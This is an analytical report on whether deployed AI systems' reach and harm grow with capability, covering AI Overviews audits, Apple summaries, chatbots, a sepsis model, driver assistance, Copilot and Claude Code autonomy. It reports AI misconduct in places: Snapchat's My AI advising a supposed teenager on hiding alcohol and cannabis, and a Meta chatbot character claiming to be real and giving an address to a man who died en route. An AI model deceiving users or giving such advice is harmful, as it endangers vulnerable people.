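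Another audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), compared the claims in 7,583 summaries collected in March and April 2026 with the full text of the cited pages. It found support for 89% of claims, compared with 67% in Oumi's audit, which checked only the linked passages. Cited pages directly contradicted 2.7% of the claims. Most of the other unsupported claims didn't appear in the cited pages, and some may have come from social media posts that the researchers didn't collect. But a typical summary makes about a dozen claims, and 58% of the summaries contained at least one that the cited pages didn't support.

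Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that the test's questions are unusually tricky, since OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had got wrong. Google prefers a version of the test with checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on the two versions, but 3 points is a lot when the measured error rate is 9%.

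These objections mostly concern the level of errors, not the trend. If faulty answer keys added 3 points to the error rate in both rounds, the true rate fell from 12% to 6%, a proportionally steeper fall than from 15% to 9%. Ordinary searches could still have shown a smaller improvement, or none. SimpleQA has only questions with one short answer, so it can't measure how well a summary handles a question that needs judgement.

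### How many wrong answers

Newspapers and websites used Oumi's percentages to estimate the total number of wrong answers. Their estimates all start from Google's 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, but make different assumptions. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which requires a summary on every search and an error in one in ten summaries. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed a summary on half of all searches and a 9% error rate, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year.

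Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States, and 13.7% of them produced a summary. The last row of the table combines that rate with Oumi's 9%.

| Source of the summary rate | Searches with a summary | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour | Wrong answers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 57 million | 500 billion |
| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 26 million | 225 billion |
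| Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 9% | 7 million | 62 billion |

The lowest estimate is about an eighth of the highest, and it isn't necessarily the best. About half of the trending searches were about sports, and many were two words long, such as a name. Only 3.4% of two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 58% of searches with six or more words and 65% of searches phrased as questions. Everyday searches might produce summaries more often. The 9% error rate comes from hard questions and may be too high for easy ones.

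Even 62 billion wrong answers a year, spread over 2.5 billion users, come to about 25 per user, or one every two weeks. Most would be trivial. In one mistake the Times found, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. This is close to what the critics describe, very many small failures that hardly anyone notices, though whether they do much harm in total depends on the minority that aren't trivial.

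### Whether the total has fallen

A fall in the error rate from 15% to 9% is a fall of 40%. Meanwhile the number of monthly users rose by a quarter, from 2 billion to 2.5 billion. If each user saw as many summaries as before, the number of wrong answers changed by a factor of

(9 / 15) × (2.5 / 2) = 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75

On that assumption, wrong answers fell by 25% while both capability and the audience grew, which counts against the total-harm claim. If the average user had seen about 1.33 times as many summaries (1 / 0.75), wrong answers would not have fallen. The dates don't quite match, since the user figures run from July 2025 into 2026 and the accuracy figures only from October to February.

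An increase of a third in summaries per user is quite possible. Google reported in July 2025 that people were making over 10% more of the kinds of queries that show summaries. In October 2026, Pichai told investors that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that people were asking longer questions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Longer questions are much more likely to produce a summary. If each user searched 10% more and the share of searches with a summary rose from 25% to just over 30%, summaries per user would rise by a third, which would cancel the whole improvement. Google hasn't published the number of summaries per user, so it's uncertain whether the total rose or fell.

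The result also depends on what counts as a failure. On Oumi's 158 matched questions, the share of summaries that were wrong or contained an unsupported claim rose from 48% to 62%. With a quarter more users and the same number of summaries per user, the number of such summaries would have grown by about 60%. A correct answer with a poor link does little direct harm, so wrong answers are the better measure. But poor links make wrong answers harder to catch, because a reader who follows a link and finds no support for the answer can't tell whether the answer is wrong or only the link is poor.

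Chandler notes that Gemini 3 on its own got 28% of questions wrong in Google's tests, and that it does better when combined with search. If those tests are even roughly comparable with Oumi's, adding search results improved accuracy more than upgrading from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 did.

### Health answers

Harm is likely to be most severe when people ask about their health. Oumi lists, alongside its own study, a Guardian report that misleading health advice in AI Overviews put people at risk of harm. Hu and colleagues had earlier examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, an audit of summaries on those subjects found that the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards.

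Agnoli and colleagues ran a larger test from 16 to 18 September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors list what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. Google showed summaries for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the summaries by the doctors' criteria. On a sample of earlier gradings, GPT-4.1 had agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

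The results vary greatly with the measure. Of the 861 summaries given a general check for false facts, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. One claim to avoid was advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Some summaries passed the general check but made a claim that doctors had warned against, so a test for obvious falsehoods alone can miss dangerous advice.

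The summaries scored 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omissions were far more common than false statements and accounted for about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy points. The summaries did much better in emergencies, directing people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. A person who delays going to hospital because of one of the remaining 5% could die.

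The 22.2% is not the share of health searches that produce a harmful claim or end in harm. Doctors wrote warnings only for some questions, probably those where a particular mistake was easy to foresee. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, although limiting the analysis to shorter questions didn't change the main conclusions. The grading system also expected somewhat longer answers than Google gives, which may have lowered the completeness scores. Because the questions differ so much from SimpleQA's, the September results don't show that the summaries became less accurate after February.

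In this test, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported 57% of the claims that could be checked, after correcting for an overly strict checking program. A summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its links supported it, and summaries without links scored about as well as those with links. Xu and colleagues had found support for about 95% of health claims, but they had only 74 health summaries, mostly from simpler searches, and used a different checker.

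Google appears to be less cautious about health than about politics. In the trending searches, summaries appeared for 26.6% of health queries and 7.5% of political ones, compared with 13.7% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger of mistakes to slow the spread of AI, which fits the political figure but not the health one. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has to consider its liability to patients, whereas a search company can show medical answers to the same patients by changing a setting.

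### Belief and the alternative

A wrong summary does harm only if someone believes it, and few people check. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. People clicked links inside the summary on about 1% of visits, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Chandler. People may search differently when a summary appears, so the gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks. But a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users found that summaries cut clicks on ordinary results, by 38% according to Xu and colleagues. The summaries did not make users more satisfied with their searches.

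People who don't click through to a source don't necessarily believe the AI summary. Some ignore it, and others already know enough to spot a mistake. But Xu and colleagues mention an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies, so at least some readers take in what they read. None of the accuracy tests measured how many people acted on a wrong answer.

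The harm from wrong summaries also depends on what people would have read otherwise. Suppose that summaries are wrong 9% of the time and that the pages people would have opened are wrong 5% of the time. The summaries then add 4 errors per 100 searches, fewer than half of the 9 they contain. If the pages are wrong 12% of the time, the summaries prevent errors on balance. As The Decoder points out, the Oumi test did not compare the summaries with ordinary results.

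The quality of the sources gives only indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites that summaries cited averaged 0.73, above the average of 0.62 for the first page of results but below the 0.78 for the top result, which people are most likely to open. A study that Xu and colleagues cite found that summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Without summaries, some of the people who saw a mistake in one would probably have read a decent encyclopedia article, while others would have found a forum post that was just as wrong.

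## AI features placed in phones, apps, hospitals and cars

AI Overviews have their audience because Google put them on its search page. Apple, Snap, Meta, Tesla and the hospital software company Epic have placed AI in very different products, and Microsoft has tried to do the same across Windows and Office. The important facts in each case are how weak the system was, who placed it, how many people it reached and what harm anyone recorded.

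### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, a group of AI features Apple introduced on its newer devices in late 2024, condenses multiple notifications into a line or two. The feature works automatically on hundreds of millions of iPhones, iPads and Macs, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Its model runs on the device and has only about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The best chatbots of the time ran on far larger models in data centres, and size is a rough guide to capability.

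In December 2024, Apple's AI summary feature turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. Willison's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* gives a second example, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". Other summaries named the wrong darts champion and claimed that a tennis player had come out, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Apple told the BBC that the summaries were optional and that it was using feedback from users to improve them. In January 2025, it switched them off for news apps.

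The harm in these reports was that some readers believed false news because it was attributed to a publisher that hadn't written it. None of the reports describes an injury.

The news summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26, the next year's iPhone software. Apple now asked people to turn summaries on or off for three groups of apps, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Anyone who turned them on for news saw a red warning that the original meaning might change. The reach of news summaries now depended somewhat more on people choosing to use them, rather than only on Apple putting them in the phone.

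A later study, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), tested Apple's model for bias, a kind of error that no publisher would complain about. The non-profit group gave the model 70,000 short texts in which a pronoun could refer to people in different professions. In 77% of cases the summary assigned the pronoun to one of them, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, compared with 50% expected by chance. About half of all the summaries (0.77 × 0.67 = 52%) therefore contained a stereotyped choice. In summaries of 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white and more than 80% of the time when the character was Hispanic or Asian.

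AppleInsider points out that the researchers made their test messages ambiguous on purpose, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary notifications. Mentioning ethnicity slightly too often is also harder to report than the false Mangione headline, because the user has no particular error to point to. The BBC noticed that headline under its own name and complained, and Apple acted within weeks.

The chip in the phone limits how many people Apple's AI features can reach. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* (2026) reports that Apple built its next generation of models with Google, and that they need an iPhone 15 Pro or later. The most advanced model that runs on the phone needs an iPhone Air or one of the two iPhone 17 Pro phones. This better model has a smaller possible audience because it needs more expensive hardware.

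### Chatbots inside Snapchat and Meta's apps

In April 2023, Snap gave all of Snapchat's roughly 750 million monthly users a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology. It appeared at the top of everyone's chat list, and only paying subscribers could remove it. By June, Snap said, more than 150 million people, about a fifth of Snapchat's users, had sent it over 10 billion messages.

Many users resented My AI's placement, and one-star reviews of Snapchat in Apple's app store rose sharply in the week after the launch, but leaving a bad review didn't remove the chatbot. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users that November, after a year of enormous publicity. Snap's count isn't comparable because it includes people who tried My AI once, but the two figures show how quickly a pinned chat can gain users.

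Snapchat's My AI ran on a model that was good for its time, but it handled teenagers, a large part of the app's audience, poorly. In March 2023, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler told it he was 15 and planning a party, and it gave him advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Fowler was an adult testing the chatbot, so the exchange is evidence of a failure but not of harm to a teenager. That October, Britain's data protection regulator warned Snap that it might not have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had done a fuller assessment.

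Meta AI was similarly placed in Meta's apps. Meta counted a billion monthly users, but its use looks more modest in surveys. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 14% of American adults said they ever used Meta AI and 44% said they used ChatGPT. The two sources can both be right, since Meta's count is worldwide and Pew surveyed only Americans, and someone who gets an AI answer from Instagram's search bar may not think of it as using a chatbot.

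The gravest reported case involved one of Meta's chatbot characters rather than its general assistant. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old American had died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot he knew from Facebook Messenger. Its messages had assured him that she was real and included an address. A benchmark score would be a poor measure of this risk, because a more capable model might have either avoided the false claim or made the character more convincing.

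### A sepsis alarm in hospital software

Epic sells the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. The software came with a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals used. The original version was a fairly simple statistical formula that combined measurements such as temperature and blood test results into a risk score. Hospitals decided whether to switch it on, so patients had no say and doctors often had little.

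In the best-known test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers checked which stays had a score high enough that the hospital would raise an alarm.

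| | Number of stays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alarm | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis, no alarm | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Alarm, with or without sepsis | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| Sepsis, alarm, and antibiotics late | 183 | 7% of sepsis cases |

Only 12% of alarms were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. There were 38 alarms for each sepsis case in which doctors hadn't already acted (last row). This figure matters most because an alarm is most useful in those cases.

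The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would do this 100% of the time, and random guessing would do it 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. Epic objected that hospitals were meant to tune the model before relying on it. Tuning the alarm threshold can trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't improve how the model ranks patients.

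Later work suggests one reason for the gap. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) got 87% when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from information that existed because doctors already suspected sepsis. Performance also varied between hospitals, from 55% to 73% across nine in one American network (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023).

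A poor predictor can still be useful. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in an emergency department, where doctors and pharmacists received alarms for only one group. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. Wong and colleagues counted missed cases, not injuries. A missed case does harm only if staff take the lack of an alarm as reassurance or if false alarms use up their attention. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

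This case is cleaner evidence on the ceiling claim than the chatbots in one way, because the model was weak at the exact task hospitals used it for and still spread through a field where mistakes can kill. But it reached far fewer people than a phone feature, so it doesn't show that a system so weak at its job could reach a billion people.

### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Tesla's driver assistance systems include Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles turns and traffic lights. The driver has to watch the road the whole time with either system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain cities.

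In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving that covered about 2.9 million cars. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis for driving past stopped school buses. These figures give a rough idea of the difference in reach, with more than 900 Teslas for each Waymo. Many of those Teslas did not use the feature, since Tesla reported only about 1.1 million paying customers for it worldwide in early 2026. A taxi also drives for much more of the day than a private car, so the gap in miles is smaller than the gap in vehicles.

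In an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, closed in April 2024, the regulator reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' misuse of the system seemed to play a part. Before the investigation closed, Tesla had recalled more than 2 million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities and estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, and such crashes are rare enough that the true reduction could be considerably smaller.

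These numbers are not enough to rank the two systems by harm. Tesla's software assists a human driver, who may prevent its mistakes or cause a crash on their own, while the other system replaces the driver. There is also no count of miles driven under the same conditions to go with the 13 fatal crashes.

Still, Tesla's system, which can't drive alone, is in millions of cars, while Waymo's, which can, is in thousands. This is the reverse of what we would expect if reach grew with capability on average. Waymo has to buy and maintain each car and get permission to operate it. Tesla could add Autopilot to cars that people were buying anyway, and for years it was standard equipment. Some of Full Self-Driving's reach comes from people choosing to pay extra for it, but they could do so by tapping a screen because the hardware was already in the car.

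### Which failures become cases

Most of these stories became known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. If 100 million phones each showed ten summaries a day, a handful of notorious headlines could result from an error rate of one in a million summaries or one in a hundred, because journalists mostly write about errors that involve famous people. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every hospital stay, including those in which the model was right.

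Records can also understate harm. A hospital that never audits its alarm will have no record of the cases it missed, and a patient's family may not know that an alarm existed.

Calling a system weak because it failed is also a problem, since every case on the list would then be both weak and harmful by definition. It is fairer to judge weakness by what people could know beforehand. By that test, Apple's model was weak, since its small size was public. Epic's is a less clear case, because the company's own figures looked respectable until outsiders checked them. My AI was not weak, at least in capability, because it used OpenAI's models, and few companies had anything better in early 2023.

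### Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot suggests that placement alone does not make an AI assistant a success. Microsoft put it into Windows, the Edge browser and Word, and got a Copilot key onto new laptops. Estimates of its audience depend heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People using Windows 11 | January 2026 | 1 billion |
| Monthly users of any AI feature in a Microsoft product | October 2025 | 900 million |
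| Business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Office | January 2026 | 450 million |
| Monthly users of any Copilot | October 2025 | 150 million |
| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2026 | 15 million |
| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | April 2026 | 20 million |
| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2026 | over 30 million |

The October figures are Microsoft's own (Microsoft, 2025). The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), and the later seat counts come from Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Microsoft (2026).

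Having Windows 11 only exposes people to Copilot, because they can ignore its button for years. The 900 million are closer to users, but they can include people who came across an AI feature while doing something else. The 150 million used a product with Copilot in its name, free or paid. Paid seats are a narrower group still, and in January they came to 3.3% of business subscriptions. Many more employees used the free Copilot Chat that came with their subscription, but Foley reports that Microsoft said on its investor call only that there were "multiples more" of them.

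Employers buy Copilot seats, but employees still have to open the tool, so the number of paid seats overstates use. When there were 20 million seats, only 20% to 30% were in use in a given week. That is 4 to 6 million people, or around 1% of Microsoft's business subscriptions. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes the percentages to an internal Microsoft memo, while Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* attributes them to surveys of companies. In the memo, the head of Copilot, Jacob Andreou, told staff that the product had to "earn the right to exist".

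Competition seems to have hurt Copilot badly. In a Recon Analytics survey of more than 150,000 Americans with paid AI subscriptions, cited by Moneywise, 68% of workers who had only Copilot used it. When workers also had ChatGPT, 18% chose Copilot, and when they had Gemini as well, 8% did. Companies that pay for several assistants may do so because their staff already dislike Copilot, so the drop probably overstates the effect of adding rivals. But it is large enough that rivals likely caused some of it.

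Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, the same family that powers ChatGPT, so a weaker model does not fully explain why it lost to its rivals. Much of the difference must lie in the quality of the product built around the model, or in habit and brand. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems to have blamed the product. According to PPC Land, he sent bug reports directly to the people building the consumer chatbot and posted detailed criticism for his engineers. Benchmarks of the underlying model would not have measured this weakness.

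Use then grew as Microsoft improved the product. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that user satisfaction had doubled in three quarters and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. On the company's October earnings call, Nadella said that daily users had risen almost 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Like the growth in Meta AI's use after Muse Spark, this supports the average claim for a tool that people must open.

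Prices and sales terms changed too. Directions on Microsoft noted in July that many customers were getting 20% to 40% off the list price, and Microsoft had begun selling Copilot in a larger bundle. Holmes reports in *Microsoft Offers Training Funds for Copilot AI Customers* that the company had also offered some large customers money to train their staff. Some of the growth came from single decisions by very large employers. England's National Health Service, for example, is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 people, few of whom will have had a say in the choice.

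### Output that appears unasked

Apple's summaries and Epic's alarms appear whether or not anyone wants them. Once the feature is on, it reaches nearly everyone who uses the product, and the number of interactions depends on how many messages arrive or how ill the patients are. The feature's quality has little effect on its reach or the number of interactions until somebody switches it off.

When people have to open an AI tool to use it, most of those who could use it don't. About a fifth of Snapchat's users used My AI, a free chatbot at the top of an app that many of them opened every day. In October 2025, the Copilots had about a sixth as many monthly users as Microsoft's AI features as a whole. Where somebody also had to pay, the share was lower, at 3% of business subscriptions in January and about 7% in July. These fractions come from different products and years, so they don't establish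 a general rule, but all are well below the reach that placement alone would suggest.

Placement still helps get people to try such tools. A survey in PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* links having Copilot at work to greater use of it at home. The difference equals about 7 million of 70 million heavy AI users. Similarly, some Google users kept using Bing after they were paid to try it, though people who already like Copilot may also be more likely to start using it at work. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* found that Copilot was gaining users who don't compare AI tools and losing those who do. If that continues, its remaining users will be the people least likely to leave when it makes mistakes.

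The two kinds of feature also differ in the harm they can do. A notification summary is a sentence long and can't hold a conversation, so a single failure usually does little harm. My AI's users sent dozens of messages each, and the man who died on his way to meet a chatbot had exchanged many messages with it. Recoupling is therefore more plausible for assistants that people open, because better quality brings more use and long conversations let each failure do more harm. For output that appears unasked, reach is limited mostly by how much embarrassment the company will accept. Apple reached that limit within weeks over false headlines, but it had no comparable reason to withdraw summaries that were only slightly biased.

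## Whether people trust better systems with more

Reach has depth when people act on a system's output without checking it, or give the system access to their files, accounts or money. A notification summary can reach hundreds of millions of people with little depth, because most of them glance at it and move on. Recoupling predicts that depth grows with capability. Depth mostly affects the severity of harm, because a wrong answer that wastes a minute when the reader catches it may do much more damage when the reader acts on it.

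### Complacency and automation bias

Pilots and plant operators used automated systems long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have studied the mistakes these people make. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine too little because it usually works. For example, a driver might stop watching the road because supervised driving software has worked well for months. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's answer despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a doctor might prescribe the drug a program recommends even though the patient's chart lists an allergy to it.

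Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't get rid of it. People often use AI to save time while they do something else, so they meet the main condition for complacency.

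An earlier experiment suggests that consistency matters as much as quality in how closely people check a system. In 1993, Parasuraman and two colleagues had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated monitor watched for faults. People noticed far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it alternated every ten minutes. When they had no other task, they noticed most failures either way. If this holds for AI, a mediocre but consistent system could also lead people to check it too little.

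### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Ordinary use can't easily show whether better AI makes people check less, because people choose their own tools. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua assigned the tools at random. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to review 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding only whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

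One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups received recommendations from an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, and Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results come from the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

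| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. But recruiters with the better AI weren't much quicker than those with no AI, and the number of sections they opened in each application hardly differed between groups. The worse AI seems to have made people think harder, perhaps because they had to decide whether to believe it.

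The experiment shows fairly well that making the AI 10 points more accurate did not visibly improve the recruiters' decisions. The evidence that it made their decisions worse is weak. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5), and the gap in the score that includes confidence is on the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

Neither AI made recruiters' decisions worse than they were without one. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular account by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with "no AI at all", but Dell'Acqua's figures don't support that.

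Overall, recruiters in this experiment trusted good AI too little, which doesn't fully fit the paper's title. If they had accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, roughly 10 percentage points more often than they were. Even with a perfect AI, recruiters wrongly rejected 15% of its recommendations.

Recruiters could still have followed the AI when it was wrong and rejected its advice when it was right. There were only two possible decisions, so rejecting a recommendation was right exactly when the AI was wrong. This means the averages in the table imply roughly how many errors recruiters caught. For every 100 applications, those with the 85% AI caught about 8 of its 15 errors and rejected 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Those with the 75% AI caught about 24 of its 25 errors and rejected 23 of its 75 correct recommendations.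 Catching 24 out of 25 seems too good for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so these estimates are shaky. But they suggest that a better AI can fail to help because people miss more of its errors and still reject much of its good advice.

Dell'Acqua attributes most of the benefit of the 75%-accurate AI to experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves. The same habit made them less accurate when the AI was perfect. The differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so they are only weak evidence.

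### Fewer errors, more of them uncaught

A fall in checking can cancel an improvement in accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and its users catch 70% of the errors. After an upgrade it gets 4% wrong, but users have come to trust it and catch only 20%. The share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught is

before: 10% × (1 − 0.70) = 3.0%

after: 4% × (1 − 0.20) = 3.2%

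The upgraded assistant makes 60% fewer errors, but users miss slightly more errors than before. The upgrade would reduce the number of missed errors only if users caught more than a quarter of those the assistant still makes. If they also start using it for more important work, each missed error will do more harm.

Dell'Acqua's theoretical model explains why sensible people might check so much less. In the model, an AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and a more precise AI gives suitable applicants high scores, and unsuitable ones low scores, more consistently. If half of all applicants are suitable, the probability that a given applicant is suitable is

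P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score carries no information, and P is always one half. Checking an applicant personally costs the recruiter C, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth, and always reveals the right answer. The recruiter therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C. The table works out the results when checking costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth.

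| AI's own error rate | Applications checked | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.2% |

As the AI improves from 75% to 85% accuracy, wrong decisions rise by more than half, because the recruiter stops checking about a third of the applications. Wrong decisions fall as accuracy improves further, because the AI makes so few errors for the recruiter to miss. Total harm can therefore rise and then fall as capability grows, even when the number of users stays the same.

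The recruiter in this model knows exactly how accurate the AI is and checks whenever checking is worth the effort, so she isn't complacent. But the model overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right. The real recruiters were right 72% of the time without help. When people check that badly, a drop in checking does less damage, and a better AI is more likely to improve the final result.

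### Habit and access in Claude Code

An agent can delete a file or send a message before anybody reads its output. Its reach is deeper when it may do more without permission. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a fellow, has linked his recruiter experiment to the spread of agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws mostly on data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

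Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic defines a *turn* as the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder, in a heading in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but more experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

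Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Some had already received enough help. New users can refuse an action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. The figures don't show whether experienced users let more mistakes through.

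People may have given the agent more freedom because the models improved, or because users got used to it. Anthropic's best evidence on this is the 99.9th-percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would probably have produced jumps. Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

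Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, points out that the longest turns then got shorter as the number of users doubled in early 2026, and rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. One rebound doesn't prove that the new model caused it, but it is a reason not to dismiss capability as a possible cause.

The changes with experience are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and those who reached 750 sessions may have been using a newer model by then. People who didn't like the agent had probably left before that point. Some of those who remained may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to change the setting. A fairer test would compare new and experienced users in the same week, on the same model and with similar tasks.

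Data from Anthropic's employees better supports recoupling. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They were presumably also getting better at giving it instructions, so the model may not account for all of the change.

Habit probably explains much of the extra freedom, which weakens the link between capability and depth. An agent could gain access simply because people have used it for a long time without a disaster. A later Anthropic study found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so habits can form fast. But people are unlikely to persist for hundreds of sessions with an agent that keeps breaking their code, so capability may determine whether they use it long enough to form the habit.

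Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. The share was lower for complex tasks partly because approving every step of a long task is impractical. An AI model classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

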